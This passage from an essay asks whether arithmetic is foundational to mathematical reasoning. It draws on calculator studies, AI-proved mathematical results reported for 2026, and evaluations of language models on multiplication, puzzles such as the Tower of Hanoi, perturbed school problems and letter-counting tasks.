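A calculator lets a child solve problems without doing the sums, so classroom studies of calculators partly test whether doing the sums matters for learning. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 such studies. In every grade except the fourth, average students who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons did better at pencil-and-paper exercises and problem-solving. In the fourth grade, at age nine or ten, sustained use seemed to hold back basic skills. Aimee Ellington pooled 54 studies in 2003 and found that calculators did not hinder students from developing mathematical skills. The gains were clearest when students could also use calculators in the test.

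These studies are reassuring about calculators, but they are weak evidence that children can do without arithmetic, because the students also had ordinary lessons and were still learning to do sums. The fourth-grade exception fits Libertus's worry that a child who relies on a calculator misses the patterns among numbers, though one exception among many grades could have other causes.

### What AI systems had proved by late 2026

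Machines seem to offer a clearer case, because they now do mathematics far beyond school algebra. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of new results on 6 October 2026, all from an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers in 372 groups. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

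*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which catalogues part of the release, includes the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems, and a result about multiplication. The school method needs about $n^2$ single-digit products to multiply two $n$-digit numbers. The best earlier methods needed a number of steps roughly proportional to $n \log n$, and the new result goes below that. A model can evidently discover something new about how fast very long numbers can be multiplied, which is a different achievement from multiplying them.

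Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that some of the results without computer-checked proofs could have problems, and soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error (a plus where there should be a minus, or the reverse). An elementary slip can therefore ruin an advanced argument, as defenders of arithmetic say.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Levent Alpöge, the mathematician who proved it with Claude, released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. Volunteers checked it within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that it is correct. The volunteers confirmed that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis and ran the proof through several independent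 checkers. Two of these checkers have been formally proved, based on set theory, never to accept a false proof.

Specialists in formal proof no longer doubt the general point. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (October 2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues called AI "remarkably good at proving theorems", although they were deeply worried about calls to formalise mathematics in a hurry.

### Which mathematics the models do well

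If the models were strong only in areas that suit fast calculation, their success would be weaker evidence of reasoning. In August 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, the mathematician Timothy Gowers considered a related possibility in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026). He noted that models could find difficult proofs, but that nearly all of their most famous results had been counterexamples, which are objects that break a supposed rule. One was the first non-sofic group, an infinite algebraic structure that finite ones cannot approximate in a certain way. Others disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry and the Jacobian conjecture in algebra.

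Checking an explicit counterexample often requires calculation. For the Jacobian conjecture, this means multiplying out some polynomials, which a computer can do very quickly. A sceptic could therefore suspect that the models succeeded by trying many candidates and testing them with software.

Gowers warned that it is hard to say which results count as counterexamples. Vinogradov proved that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. This refutes the claim that there are infinitely many exceptions, so logically one could call it a counterexample to that claim. No mathematician would, because the hard part was proving something about every large odd number. The distinction depends on whether the work lies in finding a special object or in reasoning about all objects of some kind.

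Gowers had argued that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, their speed would already have produced a flood of results, but he expected the situation to change quickly. Two months later, OpenAI published 722 papers. The Riemann hypothesis then became the clearest example of a famous problem settled by a proof rather than a counterexample. The hypothesis concerns infinitely many zeros of a particular function, so checking them one at a time could never prove it. Software can help with such a proof, but fast calculation alone cannot produce it.

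### Who does the sums

In research mathematics, a model can handle calculations in several ways. One is to write a short program and run it, as with the multiplication of 47 by 86 described earlier. This works well for searches, in which the program may test millions of candidates while the model sets the search criteria.

A proof checker can catch errors in both arithmetic and logic. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as both a programming language and a proof assistant, with a large library of verified mathematics called Mathlib. If a model writes in a Lean proof that 47 × 86 = 4042, Lean computes the product and accepts the line. If the model writes 4032 instead, Lean returns an error and the model can try again. The model can likewise retry a faulty step of logic, and so correct mistakes that would have ruined a written argument.

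Lean can't check whether the model has stated the right problem. Xena's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. In Lean, the usual whole numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so a careless statement of the theorem is false. Lean still accepts the statement as meaningful, though it would reject any attempted proof. A mistaken statement that happens to be true is more dangerous, because Lean will accept its proof. Xena found that in around 38 of about 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem.

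Similarly, someone who relies on a calculator no longer needs to multiply, but does need to know what to multiply and whether the answer is plausible. Mr N could not reliably add 2 and 2, yet he could still reject an absurd total, which is much of what a person needs to check a calculator's answers.

When a model writes out its steps, no outside program does the arithmetic. A model that gets long products right this way is doing the multiplication itself, as a person with pencil and paper does.

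### Do the machines really lack arithmetic?

The usual argument from machines is that proof doesn't depend on arithmetic, because the best AI systems get long multiplications wrong but prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

However, the failures and the successes come from different conditions. Models do badly at multiplying long numbers when they must answer at once, in a few forward passes. They prove theorems by writing at length, often with software that checks their work. In Mohsenvand's tests, the leading models got every product right when they could write at length. So we have no good example here of a system that can prove theorems but can't multiply, since these systems can do both when they are allowed to write.

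A fair comparison would test arithmetic and proof under the same conditions. Nobody asks a model to prove a hard theorem in a single forward pass, and it would surely fail. The gap between one-pass arithmetic and step-by-step proof mostly reflects how much work fits into one pass. The Delhi pupils had a similar gap within arithmetic. They scored 96% on imagined sales with paper and 1% on a market word problem without it, although the second problem was also harder.

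Some mismatch remains, since the leading models still made mistakes when adding 300- and 1,000-digit numbers, even with written steps. But a mathematician adding numbers that long by hand would probably make mistakes too, and few proofs require such sums. The mismatch shows that a reasoner doesn't need perfect arithmetic for numbers of every length, which few people dispute.

The machine equivalent of the 1995 patient would be a model that could no longer add even small numbers, with or without written steps, but could still prove theorems. The results of autumn 2026 do not include such a model.

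### Which meaning of "foundation" this refutes

The patient cases show that an educated adult who cannot recall number facts can still manipulate algebraic expressions or understand a word problem. The machine results show that a system can prove theorems even if it can't do long sums in a single pass or without help. Yang and colleagues insist that an intelligent machine must handle numbers unaided, which looks hard to defend as a requirement for mathematics, whatever its merits as a definition of intelligence.

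Correct arithmetic still matters, and OpenAI's withdrawn papers show how much damage one wrong sign can do. The patient with intact algebra would still have needed help to get a numerical answer to a word problem, though a calculator could have provided that help.

These cases weaken the idea that a sum is a small sample of reasoning, but they do not refute it. If 2 + 3 and algebra drew on a single skill, an injury that destroyed one should have damaged the other, and in these patients it did not. But 2 + 3 is a fact to recall, while a twenty-digit product requires a long procedure, and following a long procedure without error might still have a lot in common with proof. The cases also do not weaken the claim that arithmetic scores predict reasoning scores, because researchers wrote about these patients because they were exceptions.

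None of these cases can show that the harder skill would have developed without arithmetic, because arithmetic was present in each while that skill was developing. The man who could not add 2 and 3 had studied arithmetic for years at school, the children with calculators had ordinary maths lessons, and today's leading models learned from text full of worked sums.

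## The case for simple sums and puzzles as tests of reasoning

In an unfinished report on the leading models of spring 2024, Somani (2024) called arithmetic "not a critical ability", since a model can use a calculator, but still used it as a test, treating it as a simple expression of multi-step reasoning. GPT-4o got only about 60% of the sums right without a calculator. Somani saw this as a sign of a wider weakness in long chains of reasoning, where each step depends heavily on the ones before.

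### Why choose such an easy task

A sum has one right answer, and a computer can check it instantly. Puzzles with fixed rules are just as easy to mark, because a small program can replay a solution and find the first illegal move. Proofs in ordinary prose need expert readers, who are slow and sometimes disagree.

A model that fails on a research problem may lack a fact or an idea, but the methods for sums are well known, and a model has almost certainly seen long multiplication many times. Somani argues that the failures not explained by missing knowledge are genuine errors, such as ignoring instructions, making things up or forgetting an earlier result.

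A tester can make a sum harder without changing the method it requires. For example, going from four-digit to five-digit factors raises the number of single-digit products from 16 to 25. The tester can add one digit at a time to find the length at which accuracy starts to fall. Somani wrote ten random problems for every combination of lengths and used the same pairs of numbers for addition, subtraction and multiplication. An overall score such as 60% depends on the mix of lengths tested, so the accuracy at each length is more informative.

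New problems are easy to generate, and there are about 8 × 10³⁹ ways to pair two twenty-digit numbers, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Published exams don't have this advantage. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics contest. People did better on the 2025 exam and models did worse, possibly because the 2024 problems were in the models' training data.

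Finally, the steps in these problems depend on one another. One wrong carry in a long multiplication usually makes the answer wrong, whereas bad reasoning on a multiple-choice test can still lead to the right option.

However, a model may have trained heavily on one type of problem even if the specific problems in the test are new. Somani notes that even a small network can learn arithmetic on numbers of up to 20 digits if it trains on little else. A high score may therefore come from narrow training and is weak evidence about other kinds of reasoning, though a low score on a fair test is harder to dismiss.

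### Multiplication as a graph of steps

The most detailed early study of this kind is *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023). They drew each problem as a graph, with a node for every intermediate value and arrows from each value to the ones that depend on it. In 7 × 49, for example, arrows run from 7 and 9 to 63, from 63 to the carry of 6, and from the carry to the next column. The depth of the graph is the length of its longest chain of arrows, which shows how many steps must be done in sequence. Longer numbers make the graph deeper and wider.

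Besides multiplication, the team tested logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and a task that involves picking numbers from a list to get the largest total without picking two adjacent ones. For example, the best choice from 3, 5, 4 is 3 and 4, because their total of 7 is more than 5. Accuracy on all three tasks fell from near perfect to near zero as the problems grew. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right.

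To test whether the models had only lacked practice, Dziri and colleagues trained an older model, GPT-3, on about 1.8 million small multiplications. It became almost perfect on the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it on worked steps, and two much longer training runs, costing $90,000 together, made no difference. GPT-3 had learned something that worked only for certain sizes, whereas a child who can multiply three-digit numbers in columns can usually manage four digits too, if more slowly.

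Dziri and colleagues suspected that the model was matching fragments of problems it had already seen. To test this, they checked whether each step in its working, together with all the steps leading up to it, had appeared in the training problems. These fragments had appeared there more often when the model solved the problem correctly than when it got it wrong. The written steps were also a poor guide to how the model reached its answers. On four-digit by two-digit products, a size not included in its training, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one mistake in the working.

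The evidence about fragments is only a correlation, and a pupil who knows the method but is unsure of 7 × 8 would also do better on problems with familiar products. GPT-3's failure on larger problems is stronger evidence that it had not learned the general procedure. That failure is much weaker evidence about what other networks could learn, and Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford to test larger models or much more training data.

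Their analysis also shows why partly correct answers can mislead. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the factors, so 47 × 86 must end in 2 because 7 × 6 is 42. The product's first digit depends mostly on the factors' first digits. A model can learn both shortcuts and get the first and last digits of a long product right without working out the middle.

### Marcus on multiplication errors

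In the same year, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar argument in *Math is hard* (2023), using another team's results. The team's model, MathGLM, had two billion adjustable weights and was trained on 50 million arithmetic examples. It got 85% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with ChatGPT's 5%, but its accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer. A calculator would have scored 100% because it runs an algorithm for multiplying.

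Marcus concluded that such networks generalise by similarity, so they do well on problems close to their training examples but never learn an abstract rule. He and the psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar case about English verbs in the 1990s. They argued that children learn irregular past tenses such as "sang" partly by resemblance to other verbs, but regular ones such as "walked" by a rule, and that the networks of that time could not learn this rule.

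But a system can know the rule and still be less accurate on longer problems. Someone who knows long multiplication but slips once in every 200 steps will also do worse on longer products. To tell whether a system lacks the rule or just makes occasional slips, a tester has to compare familiar and unfamiliar problems of the same length, which is roughly what Dziri and colleagues tried to do with their fragments.

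Both studies are now out of date. In Mohsenvand's tests of October 2026, three leading models, using written steps, got every product right up to twenty digits by twenty. Training data can contain only a tiny share of the long fragments possible in products of this size, so matching them can't explain those results. The models may still recall single facts such as 7 × 8 = 56, as people do. Marcus was right about the models of 2023, but the claim that language models never reach a reliable general method now looks wrong, at least for numbers of this length.

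### Four puzzles from Apple

By 2025, AI companies were selling reasoning models, and Shojaee and colleagues, at Apple, tested several of them on puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks, we first move the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, then move the largest disk, then move the $n-1$ disks on top of it. If $M_n$ is the number of moves needed, then

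$$M_n = 2M_{n-1} + 1, \qquad M_1 = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M_n = 2^n - 1$$

Three disks take 7 moves, and ten take 1,023.

In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there. Blocks World requires restacking blocks into a given order.

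| Puzzle | Shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, $n$ disks | $2^n - 1$ moves | 7 to 8 disks (127 to 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping, $n$ of each colour | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing, $n$ pairs | 11 moves for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World, $n$ blocks | grows roughly in step with $n$ | by 30 blocks |

Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on puzzles of different sizes, with and without its long written reasoning, and did the same with a matching pair of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The models made 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens for each attempt. On the smallest puzzles, the versions without long reasoning did as well or better. Long reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but both versions scored zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the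 reasoning models failed, those models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

A steady rate of small slips can produce a curve that looks like a sudden "collapse", because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A solver that gets one move in 500 wrong, however large the puzzle is, will solve six disks about 88% of the time, eight disks 60%, ten disks 13% and twelve disks almost never. This can't be the whole explanation, since it doesn't account for the shorter reasoning or for models that failed an 11-move River Crossing as early as the fourth move.

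Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models the algorithm for two of the puzzles. They expected this to help, because carrying out a method should take much less work than finding one, but the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. For the Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that the difficulty lay in carrying out the moves. The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence, because the algorithm supplied was a search that tries every possible move and backs up from dead ends, and following it can take far more steps than the solution.

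Models' scores vary widely between puzzles, which makes it harder to use puzzles to measure general reasoning. Models could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web, so the models had seen fewer of them in training. If so, the scores partly measure familiarity, which the puzzles were supposed to exclude.

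### Output limits, impossible crossings and code

Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen first objected that long solutions do not fit within the models' limit of 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens a move, that is enough for 12 disks but not 13. The models failed well before that, at around eight disks, which Lawsen explained by saying that they cut their answers short. In one replication, a model stopped partway through its list of moves with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

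Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks from a revised version of their study, but they rejected the wider objection. With eight disks, the first wrong move usually came around the 40th or 50th of 255. Stopping early to save space would explain an unfinished list, but not an illegal move near the beginning. They also ruled out random word choice as the main cause, because DeepSeek-R1 still failed at eight disks when it always chose the most probable next token, and did slightly better with some randomness.

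Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether the length of the answer caused the failures. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks, so length was at most part of the problem.

Lawsen's second objection was correct. The River Crossing test included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution, and the models had scored zero for not solving them. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles too, and replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, a solvable case.

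When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable crossings, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. This makes sense because with four seats the solver can keep repeating a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, so nobody is ever separated from their own agent. With three seats there is no such routine, and few sequences of moves are safe. Adding people to the four-seat puzzle therefore made it longer but not harder, and anyone who uses size to measure difficulty has to check whether larger puzzles are actually harder.

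Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct, and they took fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. Lawsen concluded that the models understood the puzzle and had failed only at typing out the moves. Shojaee and colleagues answered that the standard program is probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce it without understanding it. They compared a model that uses code to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam.

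The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Both sets of results fit a model that can state the method for the Tower of Hanoi but can't carry it out by hand for hundreds of moves. They disagree about whether carrying it out is part of reasoning. A mathematician who explains the method correctly and then loses track at move 100 has not misunderstood the puzzle. But someone who wants a model to complete a 200-step task without supervision needs it to carry out long procedures accurately.

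Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, support the view that execution was the problem. They gave three reasoning models an explicit rule for every move and shuffled the disk labels so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves rose, in a pattern that fits small errors building up over a long text.

### The same puzzles on later models

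Newer models can handle harder problems, but they still fail at some. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty, including the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of its tests and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%. Both handled River Crossing well at every level, although the six models' average dropped sharply between the third and fourth levels. Stronger models have since replaced both.

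No model was best at everything. GPT-5 Pro failed the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, while Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved it. But GPT-5 Pro was far ahead on Boolean satisfiability, which means finding true-or-false values that meet a list of logical conditions. A researcher who used only one of these puzzles would therefore have ranked the models differently from one who used only the other.

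Some of these failures may have little to do with reasoning. Only two of the six models solved the easiest sudoku and none solved a harder one, which is odd for systems this strong. The models had to read and write each grid as a single string of 81 characters, and any formatting error counted as a failure. They might have done better with the grid laid out in rows.

Outside help makes a large difference. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave GPT-5.2 the strategy for Checker Jumping and used a separate program to split the puzzle into short overlapping stretches and settle disagreements between repeated answers by vote. This combination solved the puzzle with 17 checkers of each colour, which takes 323 moves, 80% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of many small model calls that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes over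 a million moves, without a mistake. Both results depend on the program that manages the model as well as the model itself, but they show that a model that fails to write out a long solution alone may still do nearly all the individual steps correctly.

### What a puzzle score can support

When a model fails a fair test, the failure establishes a limit under the test's conditions. For example, in 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writing out every move itself with up to 64,000 tokens, almost always failed the Tower of Hanoi with more than eight disks. This refutes the idea that a model can reliably carry out any procedure it can describe, and it gives users a reason not to leave the model alone with a long task of that kind. But the date and conditions are part of the finding, because a newer model, a different format or a program that manages the model can change the result.

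Before treating such a limit as evidence about reasoning, a researcher has to show that the puzzle has a solution, that the solution fits in the space allowed, and that the model still fails when the format changes. Asking for the method separately from the moves then shows whether the model doesn't know the method or fails to carry it out. A comparison with people would also help, since few of us could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake.

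The researcher also needs more than one kind of task. If a model fails because it can't keep track of a long chain of dependent steps, it should fail at roughly similar lengths on other tasks whose steps are about equally hard. The contrast between 100 moves in the Tower of Hanoi and four in River Crossing counts against a single limit on length, although the steps in River Crossing are probably harder. To support a claim about reasoning in general, puzzle scores would have to predict performance on very different work, such as finding a fault in a program or a gap in a proof.

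Success also supports only a narrow conclusion. A model that correctly multiplies two twenty-digit numbers in writing has worked through 400 single-digit products and their carries, which is good evidence that it can follow a long, familiar procedure. It is not evidence that the model could have found the procedure itself, because the test deliberately uses one that every model has already learned.

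## The case against judging general ability from narrow tests

If a model gets 90 out of 100 long multiplications right, and the test was a fair sample, a tester can conclude that the model can usually multiply other numbers of that length. The tester may also conclude that the model is good at careful reasoning over many steps, and so will probably be good at finding gaps in proofs. This further conclusion needs evidence that finding gaps in proofs depends on the same abilities that produced the right answers, which more multiplication tests would not provide.

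A narrow test can make a model's general ability look higher or lower than it is. The model may succeed by a method that works for nothing else, or fail for a reason that has little to do with reasoning.

### Chess as a test of intelligence

Chess was once a standard example of a task that requires intelligence. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could do nothing but play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second.

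Treating skill at chess as a sign of general ability was reasonable as long as all the good players were people. A person has to get good at chess by planning, remembering and learning from mistakes, and those abilities are useful elsewhere. Deep Blue could instead examine 200 million positions a second, which no person can do.

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, developed this into a general argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can buy skill, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying huge amounts of practice. Intelligence, in this view, is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out many details, Chollet's measure is an average over many tasks of

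$$\frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

where the difficulty of generalising is how far a task goes beyond what the system has already met. By this measure, a child who can multiply three-digit numbers after a few hundred exercises is far ahead of the GPT-3 that Dziri and colleagues trained on 1.8 million products, even if both get the same score.

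The measure is hard to apply to today's models, because outsiders rarely know what was in the training data. It is also irrelevant to many users, since someone who needs correct sums doesn't care how much training the model needed to produce them. The comparison with chess is weaker now too, because Deep Blue only played chess, while a current model can write software, prove theorems and summarise a contract. That range, rather than any single score, is some evidence of general ability.

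### School problems with new names and numbers

It is harder to tell whether a language model is using a shortcut than it was with Deep Blue, whose designers knew how it worked. GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school maths problems, is public, so a model's training data may have included the problems and their answers.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, looked for signs of this by turning 100 of the problems into templates and filling in each one 50 times with different names and numbers. The resulting 5,000 problems could be solved by the same steps as the originals. A model that had learned the method should do about as well on them, while one that had partly memorised the originals should do worse.

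They also made some problems harder by adding conditions. In one about the price of a phone call, they added a cheaper rate after 25 minutes and a discount on bills over $10. In another set, they added a clause that made no difference to the answer. For example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but two of the models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

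The figures below are percentages of correct answers for five of the 25 models, all of which developers have since replaced with stronger ones.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 87 | 79 | 42 | 22 |
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 85 | 81 | 38 | 18 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (Meta) | 74 | 75 | 28 | 19 |
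| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95 | 95 | 88 | 63 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96 | 93 | 94 | 77 |

Changing only the names in a problem made little difference to most models, but changing the numbers made more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were reproducing steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically. They found it especially telling that an irrelevant clause added to a problem still misled some models after they had seen eight solved versions of the same problem without it. The solved versions did improve the scores of some weaker models.

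### How much of the drop was real

A score on 100 questions depends partly on luck. If a model would get 80% right in the long run, the standard deviation of its score on 100 questions is about $\sqrt{100 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} = 4$, so scores from 72 to 88 would be unremarkable. Mathstral, a small model trained for mathematics, scored 80 on the original problems and averaged 74 on the new versions, a difference that chance could easily explain.

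Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov made this criticism in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2024). They used a standard statistical test to compare each model's scores on the original problems and the new versions, and found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Three models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the score on the original problems as exact, which makes small differences look more certain. In a revised version of their paper, they accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but defend their own assumptions.

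Most of the changes were in the same direction, however, which chance alone would not tend to produce. When Ivanova and colleagues considered the models together, they found weak evidence of a real decline. But they also found a possible cause other than memorisation. In one problem, the original number of toys was 62, while the template used numbers from 100 to 500. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, would get all the additions in that problem right 87% of the time with smaller numbers and 82% with the template's. That gap is nearly as large as the model's whole drop across the 100 problems, though the other templates may not have had the same effect.

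Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked this on a larger scale by rerunning 20 of the models. After allowing for some problems being harder than others, they found a significant change in only eight. They also confirmed that the new versions of the problems contained larger numbers. Once they accounted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

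Długosz and colleagues then varied the format of the solved examples each model saw before the question. The drop in Microsoft's Phi-2 disappeared when the model wrote a short program and left the calculation to a computer, which suggests its problem was arithmetic. In one small Gemma model, the drop disappeared when the examples listed the known quantities before the solution, so that model may have had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. For Mathstral and Gemma 2 9B, the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned in training.

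Similar drops in score therefore had different causes in different models. This makes it hard to treat the drop as a measure of reasoning, and it shows that arithmetic can affect scores on a test meant to measure something else. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to prevent this by choosing numbers close to the originals and checking that two of the models could add four-digit numbers almost perfectly. The check was reassuring about those two models, but it did not cover the other 23.

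### The kiwis, two years later

But Ivanova and colleagues found that the irrelevant clause significantly lowered every model's score. Neither chance nor a few larger numbers could explain a fall from 95% to 63%.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this part of the study in March with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of Mirzadeh's team worked, had not released the original irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. With these, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked 945 of the new clauses and classified only 117 as truly irrelevant. It accepted, for example, a clause about four of the boys in a problem being siblings of some of the girls, but rejected one about an item having been on sale for €12 the month before, which a reader might take as the price to use. On the 117 remaining problems,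 accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, and none of the drops was significant.

GPT-4o is the most informative case because it was also in the original study. It did badly with the unfiltered clauses and well with the filtered ones, so progress in AI can't explain the difference. Many of its apparent failures may have been reasonable guesses about what the questioner meant. School problems rarely include a number for no reason, so someone who mentions five small kiwis may well want them left out of the count.

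But the filter may have removed the clauses that were the best test. A careful reader can tell that last month's price doesn't affect this month's bill, and it is useful to know whether a model can too. The two AI systems that checked the clauses also kept very different shares of them, 12% and 36%, although neither set produced a significant drop. With only 117 problems, a real drop of two or three points would be hard to detect. Models of early 2026 could ignore a plainly irrelevant clause, but they were still easy to mislead with one that seemed relevant.

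### Counting letters and comparing decimals

In 2024, many people asked leading chatbots to count the r's in "strawberry", and the models often answered two instead of three. This mistake may not be a failure to count, because a language model does not receive letters. The tokenizer may split the word into pieces such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and the network receives an identifying number for each piece. It can count the r's only if it has learned from other text how those pieces are spelled. Someone who had heard the word but never seen it written would have a similar problem. Putting a space between the letters usually gives each one its own token, so a tester can use that format to test counting.

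Tokens are only part of the explanation. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to join the first letters of seven words, and it got 76% right, but it got only 3% right when they asked for the second letters. Both tasks require knowing how tokens are spelled, but people often make acronyms from first letters and almost never from second letters. A year later, OpenAI's o1-preview, which wrote out its reasoning before answering, got at least 99.9% right on both.

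Several models of the same period answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. This is wrong for decimals, but version 9.11 of a program or section 9.11 of a report comes after 9.9, and models have read a great deal of text that uses numbers in this way. Children who are learning decimals make the same mistake because 11 is more than 9, and a teacher would expect such a child to get other decimals wrong too. With a model, the tester has to check this, for example by asking it to compare 9.11 metres with 9.9 metres. If the model gets that wrong too, it probably has a problem with decimals. If it gets that right, the original question may have been ambiguous.

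Models sometimes fail a test for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of its questions. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes a model whose score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fell by almost half, to 25, after further training. A fault in the training had stopped the model from learning when to end its answer, so it often gave the right answer and then kept writing, and the marking software could not handle the extra text. After Li and colleagues fixed the fault and repeated the training with the same data, the score was 66, higher than before the further training. Anyone who had seen only the first result would have thought the model had become much worse at reasoning.

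### Common answers and rare ones

McCoy and colleagues wanted to predict such failures instead of collecting them one at a time. They argued that language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text, and that this should affect everything the models do, even tasks that don't involve probability. They expected a model to do better when the task is common in its training text and when the right answer is a likely piece of text.

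The reason is easiest to see in a decoding task. Given a coded message, the probability of each possible answer is

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{message}) \propto P(\text{message} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

If the model knows the code perfectly, the first factor on the right is zero for every answer except the correct one, so how likely that answer is as English makes no difference. If the model knows the code only roughly, several answers remain possible, and because of the second factor the model tends to choose the one that reads most naturally. In one test, the correct answer included "collaborate with otters", but GPT-4 wrote "others" instead of "otters".

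The results mostly fitted the predictions. The code in these tests replaced each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. It put words in alphabetical order 80% of the time but in reverse alphabetical order 32% of the time. It sorted numbers about equally well in both orders (82% and 80%), which are both common.

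GPT-4's arithmetic scores also varied between similar tasks. It got 33% right when asked to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, the rule for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but none right when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. The two rules need the same operations, so a tester who tried only one would have misjudged what the model could do. Its accuracy also depended on how the numbers were written. It got 46% of three-digit multiplications right when the numbers were in digits, and 17% when they were in words with alternating capitals, such as "tWo HuNdReD".

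Training for reasoning reduced this effect but did not remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1-preview did about equally well on the common and rare versions of most of these tasks, though a gap returned when they made the tasks harder. Its accuracy at decoding still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Today's models are much stronger than o1-preview, so the sizes of these gaps are out of date. The formula suggests that the effect should fade as a model masters a task and be easiest to find in tasks the model can barely do.

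### Why a short test works better for people

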